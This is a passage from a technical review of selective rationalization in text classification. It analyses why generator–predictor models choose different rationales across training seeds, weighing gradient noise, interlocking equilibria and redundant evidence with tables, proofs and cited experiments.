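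maximise Σ s_t · z_t + r · Σ z_t · z_(t+1) − ½ · Σ z_t², subject to Σ z_t ≤ B

where r rewards selecting neighbouring words and B is a hard limit on length. There is no length penalty to tune, and the model can't select the whole text. On long film reviews, a pass through the training data took about five times as long as with REINFORCE.

### Whether the instability goes away

The five-seed comparison by Guerreiro and Martins covers all of these models. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the lowest and highest run, with only the REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax rationales trimmed to a span:

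| Method | Hotels, label F1 | Hotels, rationale F1 | Beer, rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | .62 (.34–.72) | .14 (.12–.15) | .35 (.18–.42) |
| REINFORCE with baseline | .55 (.34–.69) | .15 (.14–.15) | .41 (.37–.42) |
| Gumbel-softmax | .74 (.65–.84) | .36 (.29–.48) | .42 (.41–.42) |
| HardKuma | .90 (.88–.92) | .52 (.37–.57) | .37 (.00–.90) |
| Sparsemax | .89 (.87–.92) | .17 (.07–.31) | .48 (.41–.55) |
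| SPECTRA | .91 (.90–.92) | .37 (.34–.40) | .61 (.56–.68) |

The two REINFORCE rows are the most direct test of the noise explanation, because they differ only in the variance of the gradient. On the beer reviews, the baseline cut the range of rationale F1 from .24 to .05, as the explanation predicts. On the hotel reviews, it didn't help, and the label scores still ranged from .34 to .69. The rationale scores there varied little but were very low. For comparison, a random selection would score about .12, because annotators marked about 10 percent of the text and the model selected 15 percent. However, the baseline was a simple moving average of the loss and could have left most of the noise in place, as the 61-word example suggests.

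Gumbel-softmax removes more gradient variance, and on hotels its scores were higher but still varied by .19 on both measures. On AGNews it did worse than plain REINFORCE, with label scores of .74 to .81 compared with .85 to .86. Lower variance isn't enough to prevent collapse, since Guerreiro and Martins report that the Gumbel-softmax model, like both REINFORCE versions, tended to collapse to the full text or to nothing and needed a cumbersome search for settings.

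HardKuma did much better on labels, and Guerreiro and Martins found it far easier to tune. They suspect that its control over length and the lower variance of its gradients explain this, but their experiment can't separate the two. HardKuma can still collapse, as the .00 on beer shows. Jain and colleagues, who got much worse results from the same kind of gate with BERT, suggest a cause unrelated to noise. Such gates tend to set the vectors of unselected words to zero, which may disturb a pretrained network when only its top layers can adapt, and they trained only the top two.

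Removing sampled masks steadies the label scores but not the rationales. Sparsemax's rationale F1 on hotels ranged from .07 to .31, a wider range than REINFORCE's. This is partly because its rationales were short. They covered only 2 to 4 percent of the text, and a perfect selection of 2 percent could score at most about .33.

A variant called fusedmax gives stronger evidence. It pulls the weights of neighbouring words towards each other, much as the continuity penalty does. On the beer reviews, the model selected 3 percent of the text with one seed and 98 percent with another, while the squared error stayed between .017 and .019. The gradients were exact and the masks were not random, so sampling noise can't have caused this difference. It was probably caused by the pull between neighbouring words, with no limit on length to oppose it.

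SPECTRA has such a limit, and its results are the steadiest overall, though its rationale F1 on beer still varied by .12. Because it removes both the sampling and the length penalty, its results don't show which of them caused the instability.

Another experiment by Guerreiro and Martins does the reverse, keeping the sampling but removing the penalties. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the rationale was a set of links between their words. The sampled version had to link every word to exactly one word in the other sentence, so it could not collapse and needed no length penalty. Over three seeds, its accuracy varied by about .01, no more than that of the deterministic versions. Sampling alone evidently doesn't have to make accuracy unstable, although the task is different and the paper doesn't compare the links from different seeds.

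The noise explanation also predicts that longer texts should be less stable, because more words share each loss. But in Jain and colleagues' results with REINFORCE, the range was widest on SST's short sentences and narrowest on MultiRC's passages, which average almost 300 words. The datasets also differ in size and difficulty, and each had its own hyperparameter search, so this is only weak evidence that text length isn't the main factor.

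Yu and colleagues favour a different explanation but concede part of this one. Their generator learns only through a predictor that uses soft attention, which gives every word some weight, because that gradient is "much more stable" than REINFORCE's. Yet in one test they trained a predictor for 20 passes on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which rarely discusses palate. A generator that then learned purely through soft attention still selected the opening sentence in 97 percent of the reviews. They suspect that the overtrained predictor passed back almost no gradient. That would also be an optimization failure, but more samples or a better baseline could not fix it.

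They also argue that exact gradients don't solve one problem with sparse attention. If a sentence gets a weight of zero, the predictor never trains on it and so predicts badly from it. Switching to that sentence would then increase the loss, so a more accurate gradient wouldn't lead the generator to give it any weight, even if it is the best evidence in the text.

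## The view that the generator and predictor trap each other

Yu and colleagues object to sparse attention because switching to text the predictor hasn't trained on increases the loss. The same objection applies to rationale models in general. They call the result interlocking, where each network makes the other's poor choice look best, so neither changes. Even without noise or penalties, a run could settle on a poor rationale, and which one would depend on its starting point. Since the seed sets much of the starting point, interlocking is an obvious possible explanation for why retraining changes the result.

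### A game with two stable outcomes

Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a text of two sentences. The generator selects one of them, and sentence 1 is the more informative. The predictor can be good at reading sentence 1 or sentence 2, but not both. Their example gives each combination the following loss:

| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
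| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1, but the one with a loss of 2 is also stable. If only the generator switches to sentence 1, the loss rises from 2 to 10. If only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. Both would have to switch at once to reach the loss of 1. Both combinations are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither the generator nor the predictor can lower the loss by switching alone.

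The same numbers show how the start decides the end. Let p be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1. The predictor's expected loss is

fitting sentence 1: 1 · p + 20 · (1 − p) = 20 − 19p

fitting sentence 2: 10 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 + 8p

The first is lower only if p is above 2/3. A predictor that receives both sentences equally often will therefore fit the worse one. Now let q be the probability that the predictor fits sentence 1. The generator's expected loss is

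selecting sentence 1: 1 · q + 10 · (1 − q) = 10 − 9q

selecting sentence 2: 20 · q + 2 · (1 − q) = 2 + 18q

Here the first is lower if q is above 8/27, or about 0.30.

A run ends with sentence 1, the better one, if p and q both start above their thresholds, because each pushes the other up, and with sentence 2 if both start below. If both start at 0.5, the predictor moves towards sentence 2 while the generator moves towards sentence 1, so the outcome depends on which learns faster. If each probability changes in proportion to the slope of the expected loss, a run that starts there reaches sentence 1 as long as the predictor learns less than about 1.5 times as fast as the generator. If they learn equally fast, the run reaches sentence 1 whenever the starting values of p and q add up to more than 26/27, or about 0.96. A run that starts with both at 0.5 then finds sentence 1, while one that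 starts with both at 0.45 gets trapped with sentence 2, and a change of seed could easily shift the starting values by that much.

Some evidence suggests that relative speed matters in real models too. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained RNP with different learning rates for the two networks. Rationale F1 was usually better when the predictor had the lower rate, and best when that rate was about a fifth of the generator's. Yu and colleagues did the opposite, using a rate of 0.001 in general but 0.0001 for the policy gradient (REINFORCE) updates that train RNP's generator. This may have made their baseline easier to trap, although equal learning rates don't guarantee equal speed when the networks get different kinds of gradient.

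*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) derives formulas for how a selecting model and a classifying model learn together in a simple setting. With hard selection, the selecting model improves slowly at first and faster later. The slow start gives a predictor time to fit poor selections, but the later improvement suggests training can also recover from them.

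### Why the loss is concave

The losses in the two-sentence game are invented. Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds for any losses and any number of sentences, as long as the generator selects one per text. Write π for the generator's selection policy, meaning the probabilities that it assigns to the sentences of each text, and θ for the predictor's weights. L(π, θ) is the expected prediction loss, and

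L*(π) = min over θ of L(π, θ)

is the loss that remains once the predictor has fully adapted to the policy. The theorem says that L* is concave. For any two policies π1 and π2 and any β between 0 and 1,

L*(βπ1 + (1 − β)π2) ≥ β · L*(π1) + (1 − β) · L*(π2)

The proof takes three steps:

1. Keep the predictor fixed. The expected loss is then each sentence's loss times its probability of selection, added up and averaged over the texts, so it is linear in the policy.
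2. Let θ_mix be the best predictor for the mixed policy. By linearity, the loss of the mixture is β · L(π1, θ_mix) + (1 − β) · L(π2, θ_mix).
3. A predictor trained for π1 alone does at least as well on π1 as θ_mix does, so L(π1, θ_mix) ≥ L*(π1). The same goes for π2. Substituting both into step 2 gives the theorem.

L* is the minimum of many linear functions, one for each possible predictor, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The two-sentence game has two of these functions, 20 − 19p and 2 + 8p. Their minimum is 2 at p = 0, rises to 7.33 at p = 2/3, and falls to 1 at p = 1. A run that starts near p = 0 and always moves downhill will never cross the peak at p = 2/3 to reach the lower value at p = 1.

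A concave function has its lowest values at the corners, which here are policies that always make the same choice for a given text. A poor corner is a trap only if the loss rises on the way out of it, and concavity doesn't guarantee that. A concave loss can also fall all the way from the worse sentence to the better one, either in a straight line or along a curve.

The theorem is also about selection probabilities, while training adjusts the weights of a network that reads every text, so changing the selection for one review generally changes it for others. RNP usually selects individual words. If it draws them independently, the expected loss is linear in each word's probability but not in all of them together, so the proof covers changes to only one word's probability at a time.

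### When the trap disappears

Yu and colleagues trace the concavity to step 3, where one predictor that serves several selections does worse than several specialists would. Suppose instead that a single predictor can fit both sentences as well as the specialists do. Its loss is then 1 on sentence 1 and 2 on sentence 2 for any mixture, so

L*(p) = 1 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 − p

This is a straight line that falls towards the better sentence, so the trap disappears. Joint training therefore causes lock-in only if the predictor has too little capacity to fit both sentences or has not finished learning. Yu and colleagues analyse a predictor with ample capacity only for soft attention and don't draw this conclusion for hard selection.

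The predictor probably doesn't lack capacity, since a network that can classify whole reviews should be able to handle two kinds of sentence. It is more likely undertrained. When p is close to 0, the predictor learns sentence 1 only slowly, while the generator keeps reducing p. The same mechanism could keep a collapsed run from recovering. A predictor trained only on full texts may do badly on short selections, so any move towards a shorter rationale would raise the loss.

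Training the predictor on random selections doesn't solve this. In their study of cross entropy, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor for 300 passes on the beer appearance reviews, drawing a new random 12.5 percent of the words each time. They then froze it and trained a generator for another 300 passes. In principle, such a predictor could judge any selection fairly, but the model didn't work at all. They blame the low share of useful words. In a review of 141 words, a random selection has about 18 words, and only about 3 of them belong to the part that annotators would mark.

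If the predictor already favours the wrong sentence, freezing it makes the generator get stuck more easily. Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, argue that this happens because the generator's concave loss no longer changes, but the reason is simpler. By step 1 of the proof, a frozen predictor makes the loss linear. If q is frozen below 8/27, the loss slopes towards sentence 2, and further training of the generator can't change the slope.

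The loss can have a hump between two generator strategies no matter how capable the predictor is. The straight line above relies on the assumption that the choice of sentence reveals nothing about the label, but a generator that reads the full text can make its choice depend on the label. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a generator that selects a single comma from every text of one class and a single period from every text of the other. A predictor fitted to this code can be perfectly accurate, and so can one fitted to the reverse code. But if the generator uses each code half the time, the punctuation reveals nothing, and with two equally common labels the best possible cross-entropy loss rises from 0 under either code to 0.69.

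*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes such a code. In one experiment, the generator also received a label predicted from the full text, and the two networks learned to use a period for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial rationalization, blame a predictor that is too powerful, because it can recognise trivial patterns. Extra capacity removes the trap in the two-sentence game but makes it easier for the networks to settle on a private code.

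### Experiments that induce interlocking

Yu and colleagues tested RNP on beer reviews in which they deliberately made the first sentence attractive to the model. The first sentence usually describes the beer's appearance. It contains the annotated evidence for aroma in only 0.5 percent of test reviews and for palate in only 0.2 percent, so a model trained to predict either rating should almost never select it.

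In the first experiment, Beer-Skewed, the predictor trained on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. Then a new generator was added, and both networks trained as usual. The second experiment, Beer-Biased, had no pretraining but added a comma or a period to the beginning of each review. With a bias of 0.8, positive reviews got a comma 80 percent of the time and a period otherwise, and negative reviews got the reverse. The punctuation was always a less reliable clue than the true rationale.

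The table gives RNP's results in percent, with its results from ordinary training in the first row:

| Setting | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: rationale F1 | Aroma: first sentence selected | Palate: accuracy | Palate: rationale F1 | Palate: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 65.9 | not given | 83.8 | 51.0 | not given |
| Skewed, 10 passes | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 |
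| Skewed, 15 passes | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 |
| Skewed, 20 passes | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| Biased, 0.70 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 |
| Biased, 0.75 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| Biased, 0.80 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |

Beer-Skewed is the better evidence for a trap. After 20 passes of pretraining, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, by 7 points on aroma and 8 on palate. The texts and the networks were the same, so a better solution existed that the run didn't reach. On aroma, the model mostly recovered from 10 passes of pretraining but not from 20, as one would expect if there were a boundary between two outcomes.

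Poor gradients are a less likely cause here than in Yu and colleagues' soft-attention test, because REINFORCE doesn't need a gradient from the predictor. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the predictor may have memorised the openings of many training reviews in 20 passes. Selecting the first sentence would then give a very low training loss, and the generator would be minimising its objective correctly even though results on new reviews were bad.

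In Beer-Biased, raising the bias from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the rationale F1 for aroma from 63.4 to 3.4, while accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 83.3. The small drop in accuracy weakens the case for calling this a trap, because the first sentence with its punctuation was almost as good as the true rationale by the model's own objective. The palate result at a bias of 0.75 is stronger evidence of a trap, since accuracy fell by about 4 points compared with a bias of 0.7.

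The generator seems to have learned to select by position more than by symbol. Yu and colleagues measured the selections on reviews without the added punctuation, and at a bias of 0.8 the aroma model still selected the first sentence in 99.9 percent of them. When they repeated the test with punctuation, accuracy hardly changed in any setting. If the first test had removed the predictor's main clue, restoring it would probably have changed accuracy more, so the accuracy figures probably come from a different set of reviews.

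Interlocking can also begin with the generator. In *FR*, Liu and colleagues pretrained RNP's generator to select a review's first word if the label was positive and omit it if the label was negative. They stopped once this signal matched the label in a chosen share of reviews, and then trained the generator together with a new predictor on palate. Rationale F1 was 65.5 in ordinary training, 43.9 when they stopped pretraining at 63.1 percent, and 8.8 when they stopped at 75.5 percent. Accuracy was 90.0, 87.2 and 87.6, respectively. In the 75.5 percent run, the early signal was wrong for about a quarter of the reviews, but the final model was right for almost 88 percent, so joint training must have improved on the signal without moving the generator to the words that people marked.

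Neither paper reports the spread across seeds for these experiments. The drop from 63.4 to 52.3 at a bias of 0.75 could be chance, given how much RNP's rationale F1 on aroma can vary in ordinary training, but the drop to 3.4 is too large for that.

### Signs of interlocking in ordinary training

Induced interlocking shows only that the trap exists. Yu and colleagues also looked for it in RNP's ordinary training on beer reviews. In each of the first seven passes, the models for aroma and palate selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20 percent of the texts. In each of the first six, the palate model also selected comments on aroma in more than 20 percent of the texts. Ratings of different aspects tend to agree, so these sentences predict the label fairly well. Yu and colleagues saw no severe problem of this kind for appearance.

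They interpret these early selections as a sign that RNP was trapped. But a run that selects the wrong sentence for seven passes and then stops selecting it was not trapped. They do show examples of trained models that still select the overall verdict, but they don't count how often this happens.

In a more extreme example from *FR*, an RNP model trained on aroma correctly labelled a review negative after selecting only a hyphen. The annotators had marked the passage beginning "stale cereal grains dominate". Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained generator may happen to select hyphens in negative reviews, the predictor then learns that a hyphen means negative, and the generator learns to keep selecting hyphens.

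*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that the networks in its sentence-selecting rationale model developed such codes in most cases, usually based on position and often involving the first sentence. To avoid these codes, the study rejected any saved model whose selections for the two classes came from clearly different parts of the text. It doesn't report how often this happened or whether the same code came back with another seed.

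The most detailed account of ordinary training comes from the cross-entropy study of Liu and colleagues. They split the prediction loss into two parts. For a rationale Z, a label Y and the predictor's output Ŷ,

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + KL( P(Y|Z) ‖ P(Ŷ|Z) )

H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label that would remain for a perfect reader of the rationale. It measures how informative the selected words are and doesn't depend on the predictor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. The generator should minimise only the first term, but it is trained on the sum of the two.

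Suppose that one sentence indicates the correct label 95 percent of the time and another 85 percent. The uncertainty that remains about the label is 0.20 for the first sentence and 0.42 for the second (in natural-log units). If the predictor correctly gives the label indicated by the weaker sentence a probability of 85 percent, its loss is 0.42. If it has rarely received the stronger sentence and gives the indicated label a probability of only 60 percent, the misfit adds 0.33, for a loss of 0.53. The generator will therefore favour the weaker sentence. The stronger sentence gives a lower loss only when the predictor gives the indicated label a probability of at least 68 percent, and the predictor won't learn to do so unless the generator selects that sentence often enough.

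Liu and colleagues then looked for signs of this. They compared RNP's masks between training steps on appearance reviews. The generator explored widely at first, but after about 100 passes only about 2 words changed per step in a text of 256. Rationale quality had stopped improving by then. The predictor's accuracy kept rising on the training texts but not on held-out texts, so it was overfitting to a narrow set of selections. An indirect measure of overfitting, how sharply the predictor's output can change with its input, also kept growing for a long time.

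These measurements show that the generator soon stops exploring, as the lock-in view predicts. But the generator would also stop changing its masks if it had found the best rationale, so narrow sampling doesn't prove that it is trapped.

A second test addresses this problem. Liu and colleagues gave trained RNP predictors the words that annotators had marked in hotel reviews. Sometimes the predictors were much less accurate on these words than on the generator's selections. If the marked words are the most informative ones, as Liu and colleagues assume, the difference must come from misfit.

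This assumption is questionable. On hotel cleanliness, for instance, RNP predicts 97 percent of the labels correctly even though its selections agree poorly with the annotations. Other parts of the review may indicate the label just as well. The marked passages are also shorter than RNP's usual selections, covering 9 to 12 percent of the text instead of about 15, and the change in length alone could hurt a predictor's performance. A fairer test would be to train a new predictor on the marked words and compare its loss with RNP's.

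### The missing link to seeds

None of these experiments shows that ordinary random seeds lead to different traps. In the induced cases, the researchers chose the starting state. Liu and colleagues tracked training within a run and didn't compare where different seeds end up.

Interlocking doesn't always make runs differ, and it may even make them more alike. In the hardest palate settings, the model selected the first sentence in every review, and other seeds would probably have done the same. Interlocking causes variation only if ordinary starting points lie on both sides of the boundary, as 0.5 and 0.45 do in the two-sentence game. Nobody seems to have measured where they lie for RNP, but Liu and colleagues' account suggests that most lie on the good side. They argue that early in training the predictor fits all selections about equally badly, so the misfit term doesn't favour any of them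 and the generator tends to select informative words. They add that plain RNP finds relatively good rationales in most cases.

The best circumstantial evidence for this view comes from combining two papers. Yu and colleagues saw signs of interlocking on aroma and palate but not on appearance. In Liu and colleagues' five-seed experiment, RNP's rationale F1 also varied more on aroma and palate than on appearance. But with five seeds, the difference between palate and appearance could be due to chance. F1 also varied less than half as much on palate as on aroma, even though palate was the aspect on which RNP was easiest to trap. The two papers also used different versions of RNP. One selects whole sentences and learns by policy gradient, while the other selects words and uses Gumbel-softmax.

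Researchers could test this view directly with little more than the models from an ordinary five-seed experiment. They would take two runs that select different words and give each predictor the other run's rationales. If the predictors have specialised, both should do clearly worse on the unfamiliar selections. This would confirm that neither run can easily switch, but not that either has a poor rationale. To test that, they would check that neither generator uses a code, then train a new predictor on each set of rationales. If one set gives a clearly higher loss on held-out texts, that run was stuck with a worse solution. If the losses are equal, the two runs' rationales are equally good.

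## The view that many texts contain several sufficient rationales

Two runs can select different words without either failing. Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short, interpretable and sufficient, meaning that the selected words lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. They don't require it to be unique. A film review may call the plot gripping, praise the lead actor and end with a recommendation, and any one of these phrases may be enough to predict a positive label. If the length limit allows only one, the loss is equally low for all three, and the seed may determine which one the generator selects.

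Apicella and colleagues use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models give the same label but rely on different evidence. It is one form of the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's 2001 term for cases where several competing models describe the same data equally well. On this view, noisy gradients and interlocking would not be needed to explain why rationales differ.

### How often two well-trained runs would agree

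Suppose a review contains m separate phrases that predict the label equally well, the length limit allows only one, and each run is equally likely to select any of them. Two runs then select the same phrase with probability 1/m. With three phrases, two perfectly trained runs agree a third of the time and otherwise share no selected words, so their expected overlap is 1/3.

Exact ties are rare in real texts, and a slight advantage for one phrase makes agreement more likely. If runs select the three phrases with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A looser length limit also increases overlap. With four equally good phrases of the same length, the expected overlap is 0.25 if the limit allows one phrase and 0.39 if it allows two.

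However, a generator's selections are not independent across reviews. A run that has learned to select closing recommendations will probably do so in most reviews. One pair of runs may therefore agree on almost every review and another pair on almost none. Agreement would average 1/m only over many pairs, so comparing two seeds would reveal little about m.

Film reviews seem to contain several sufficient rationales. Yu and colleagues describe the human annotations of the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark as "over-complete" because they often include several phrases that are each highly predictive of the label. RNP's selections on these reviews had a recall of 21 percent and a precision of 36 percent. Redundancy could explain the low recall, since a model needs only some of the marked phrases. It explains the low precision less easily, because almost two thirds of the words RNP selected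 were unmarked, even though the annotators had marked more than was needed to predict the label.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, offer a way to count the alternatives. They search for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that lead a model to the same decision when all other features are missing. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) gives the definition for a whole collection of such subsets with no features in common. For a classifier f and a threshold τ, the collection has to meet three conditions:

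- f reaches τ on each subset alone;
- f doesn't reach τ on any smaller part of a subset;
- f doesn't reach τ on the words that remain after removing all the subsets.

Suppose the threshold is a probability of 0.9, and three phrases in a review give probabilities of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60 on their own. If no smaller part of either stronger phrase reaches 0.9, and neither does the rest of the review, the collection has two subsets, so m is about 2. This count leaves out alternatives that share some words, so it may understate how many different rationales are sufficient. It also depends on the classifier, which may behave oddly on fragments if it was trained on full texts.

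If redundancy is the cause, runs with different rationales should also be about equally accurate. Glockner and colleagues report a clear counterexample on MultiRC, where a run that never selected a marked sentence had an accuracy of 61.3 percent, compared with 69.9 and 69.0 for the other two seeds. Three ordinary BERT classifiers scored between 65.5 and 69.0 percent. The least accurate run had failed, and its rationales were not an equally good alternative. The other two runs might still differ from each other because of redundancy, since each missed the marked sentences in almost half of the questions.

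### Why part of a rationale is often enough

Even when people would regard two phrases as parts of one rationale, the training objective may do little to reward selecting both. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, explain this with the comment "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half shows that the comment is positive, so once the generator has selected one, adding the other hardly improves the prediction.

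MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the usual criterion for choosing a rationale. The mutual information between the label Y and a rationale Z is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

which is how much the rationale reduces the uncertainty about the label. For a rationale with two parts, R1 and R2,

I(Y; R1, R2) = I(Y; R1) + I(Y; R2 | R1)

The last term is the information R2 adds about Y when R1 is already known. If R1 and R2 carry similar information about Y, this term is smaller than I(Y; R2), the information R2 gives about Y on its own.

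For example, let half of all comments be positive, and let each part indicate the correct label 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. In natural-log units, the uncertainty is then as follows:

| Selected words | Remaining uncertainty | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50% |
| R1 only | 0.20 | 95% |
| R2 only | 0.20 | 95% |
| Both | 0.08 | 95% |

One part removes 0.49 of the uncertainty, and adding the other removes only another 0.12. Accuracy doesn't improve, because the two parts contradict each other in 9.5 percent of the comments, and the predictor does no better than chance on those. If the length penalty for the extra words exceeds 0.12, the best rationale has only one part, and R1 and R2 are tied.

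The predictor's output function, typically a sigmoid or softmax, adds to the effect because it flattens out as the prediction becomes more certain. Suppose that each part adds 3 to the score that goes into a sigmoid. The probability of the correct label rises from 0.50 to 0.95 with one part and to 0.998 with both. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05 after the first part, so the generator's training signal to find more is only a tenth as strong.

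Liu and colleagues concede in an appendix that adding words to a rationale doesn't always bring diminishing returns. In "not good", for instance, "good" alone is misleading and "not" alone conveys little, so each word is worth more when the other is present. Redundancy depends on the text, and the objective can determine a rationale quite precisely where the evidence consists of words that are informative only in combination.

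Using real beer reviews, Liu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the words that annotators had marked for aroma with random other words from the same review, then gave the result to a trained RNP predictor. Accuracy rose and the loss fell as the share of marked words increased, but both changes slowed once that share exceeded about 60 percent. They report the same pattern for beer appearance and two hotel datasets.

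This means the selected words could differ a lot between seeds, since two runs with an F1 of 0.6 may share as little as a fifth of them. The experiment doesn't show that they do, however, because Liu and colleagues chose the replacement words themselves and didn't compare the selections of different runs.

Their remedy changes what the generator optimises. The predictor still minimises the prediction loss, but the generator now maximises the norm, or length, of the vector by which the predictor's network represents the selected words. A network tends to give a small norm to input that it hasn't learned to use. In the replacement experiment, the norm kept rising with the share of marked words, and it rose faster near the end. Over five seeds, the average rationale F1 and its standard deviation changed as follows:

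| Dataset | RNP | Norm objective |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 72.7 (2.1) |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 (10.4) | 68.7 (1.1) |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 (1.4) | 48.6 (0.6) |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 39.8 (0.6) |

The much smaller spread on aroma would be expected if the old objective had left the rationale undetermined. But three other methods that Liu and colleagues tested kept the usual mutual-information criterion and also had a smaller spread on aroma than RNP, at 2.1, 2.5 and 6.6. One or two bad RNP runs would explain this pattern just as well. The spread didn't shrink on appearance, and with BERT the norm objective varied more than the RNP results that Liu and colleagues quote for comparison (4.5 against 2.5 on aroma).

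### How selection can link meaningless words to the label

The alternative rationales so far have all contained real evidence, but a selection can also be sufficient for its own predictor without containing any. In their paper on adversarial rationalization, Liu and colleagues show an RNP model that correctly labels a beer's appearance positive after selecting only a full stop. They say they cherry-picked this example, but the mechanism behind it is general.

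Suppose that every review contains both a full stop and a comma, and that half of the reviews are positive. The presence of a full stop then reveals nothing about the label. Now let the generator select a full stop in 80 percent of the positive reviews and a comma in the rest, and do the reverse in negative reviews. Among the selected words, a full stop now means positive with a probability of 80 percent. In symbols, with g for the generator,

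P(positive | full stop) = 0.5, but P(positive | full stop, g) = 0.8

The selection created this correlation, which is absent from the original data. Joint training can then strengthen it, as with the hyphen in the earlier aroma example.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. They trained a generator on the length and continuity penalties alone, so that it selected about 10 percent of each beer review without regard to the aroma rating. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real evidence.

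The 95 percent training accuracy did not carry over to held-out reviews, so much of it was memorisation. The 58 percent is also an inexact measure of the evidence in the fragments, because it comes from a predictor trained on full reviews. Still, the result shows that high training accuracy does not prove a rationale is meaningful, and the generator learns from that accuracy during training.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a more extreme case, in which the accuracy does carry over to new data. They trained L2X, a similar jointly trained model, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel selected out of 784. It reached 96.0 percent accuracy on test images. A separate evaluator, trained on random subsets of pixels, reached only 11.4 percent on the same selections, close to the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing. The generator had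 classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

Codes like this greatly increase the number of solutions. If the predictor can tell which pixel the generator selected, each of the ten digits can have its own pixel. There are 784 · 783 · … · 775 ways to assign them, or about 8 × 10^28, and the prediction loss does not favor any of them. Text allows fewer codes, since a code has to use words or positions available in almost every text. But two runs with different codes could still be equally accurate and select entirely different words, which would look just like redundancy.

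To detect codes, Liu and colleagues train an attacker, a second generator that tries to select words from a review that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review, but it can't find actual praise in a thoroughly negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against plain RNP, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when Liu and colleagues also trained the predictor to give each label a 50 percent probability on the attacker's selections.

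Success against RNP doesn't prove that every flipped label came from a meaningless pattern, since many reviews contain both praise and complaints. The training method improved rationale F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine comparisons with RNP on beer reviews. However, Liu and colleagues used the same seed for all their text experiments, and RNP varies so much on aroma that gains of 3 to 5 points from one seed are weak evidence there.

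### What two trained models gain from each other's rationales

If different runs find different pieces of real evidence, combining them should help. In *Interactive Rationale Extraction for Text Classification*, Dai, Kim and Goebel combined pairs of independently trained generator-predictor models. The models in each pair had the same architecture and settings, except that one had a hidden dimension of 100 and the other 120. They used six seeds for each of four settings, on IMDB film reviews and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on 20 topics. They discarded 4 of the 24 pairs because the two models' validation accuracies differed by more than 3 points.

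When the two models predict the same label, the method keeps that label. When they disagree, each predictor also reads the other model's rationale. If only one of the rationales makes the other model's predictor change its label to match, the method chooses that rationale and its label. Otherwise, it chooses the more confident model.

With the shorter rationales, IMDB accuracy rose from 81 percent for each model to 83 percent for the pair, and Newsgroups accuracy rose from 55 and 54 percent to 58 percent. With longer rationales, accuracy rose 2 points on both datasets. The models disagreed on 17 percent of the IMDB reviews when using the shorter rationales. The chosen label was right in about 65 percent of the disagreements settled by the exchange and 59 percent of those settled by confidence.

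These gains show that the two models made partly different errors, but averaging two classifiers' predictions often improves accuracy too, and Dai and colleagues don't compare their method with a simple average. The method also used confidence to settle more than half of the IMDB disagreements. These include cases where both predictors change their labels after the exchange, probably because each rationale contains clear evidence for its own label, and cases where neither changes because the two predictors read the same words differently. Reporting the two separately would have made the experiment more informative.

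The other 83 percent of reviews, where the models agreed on the label, matter more for the question of redundancy. Two different rationales could both be sufficient in these reviews, but the method doesn't need to exchange them. Dai and colleagues suspect that looser limits lead the two rationales to share more of the strong clues, but they don't report the overlap.

They also showed three people 40 chosen and 40 rejected rationales without the reviews. The readers were nearly as accurate on the rejected rationales (48, 70 and 65 percent) as on the chosen ones (53, 70 and 70 percent). All the rationales came from reviews on which the models disagreed, which were probably harder than average.

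### How much people differ in their own explanations

People who agree on a label don't all point to the same words either. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 French-speaking readers with 100 language models that differed only in their training seed. Both groups classified short newspaper excerpts as news or opinion. The readers highlighted the words that had influenced them, using three levels of importance. For the models, layer-wise relevance propagation scored each word by tracing the prediction back through the network.

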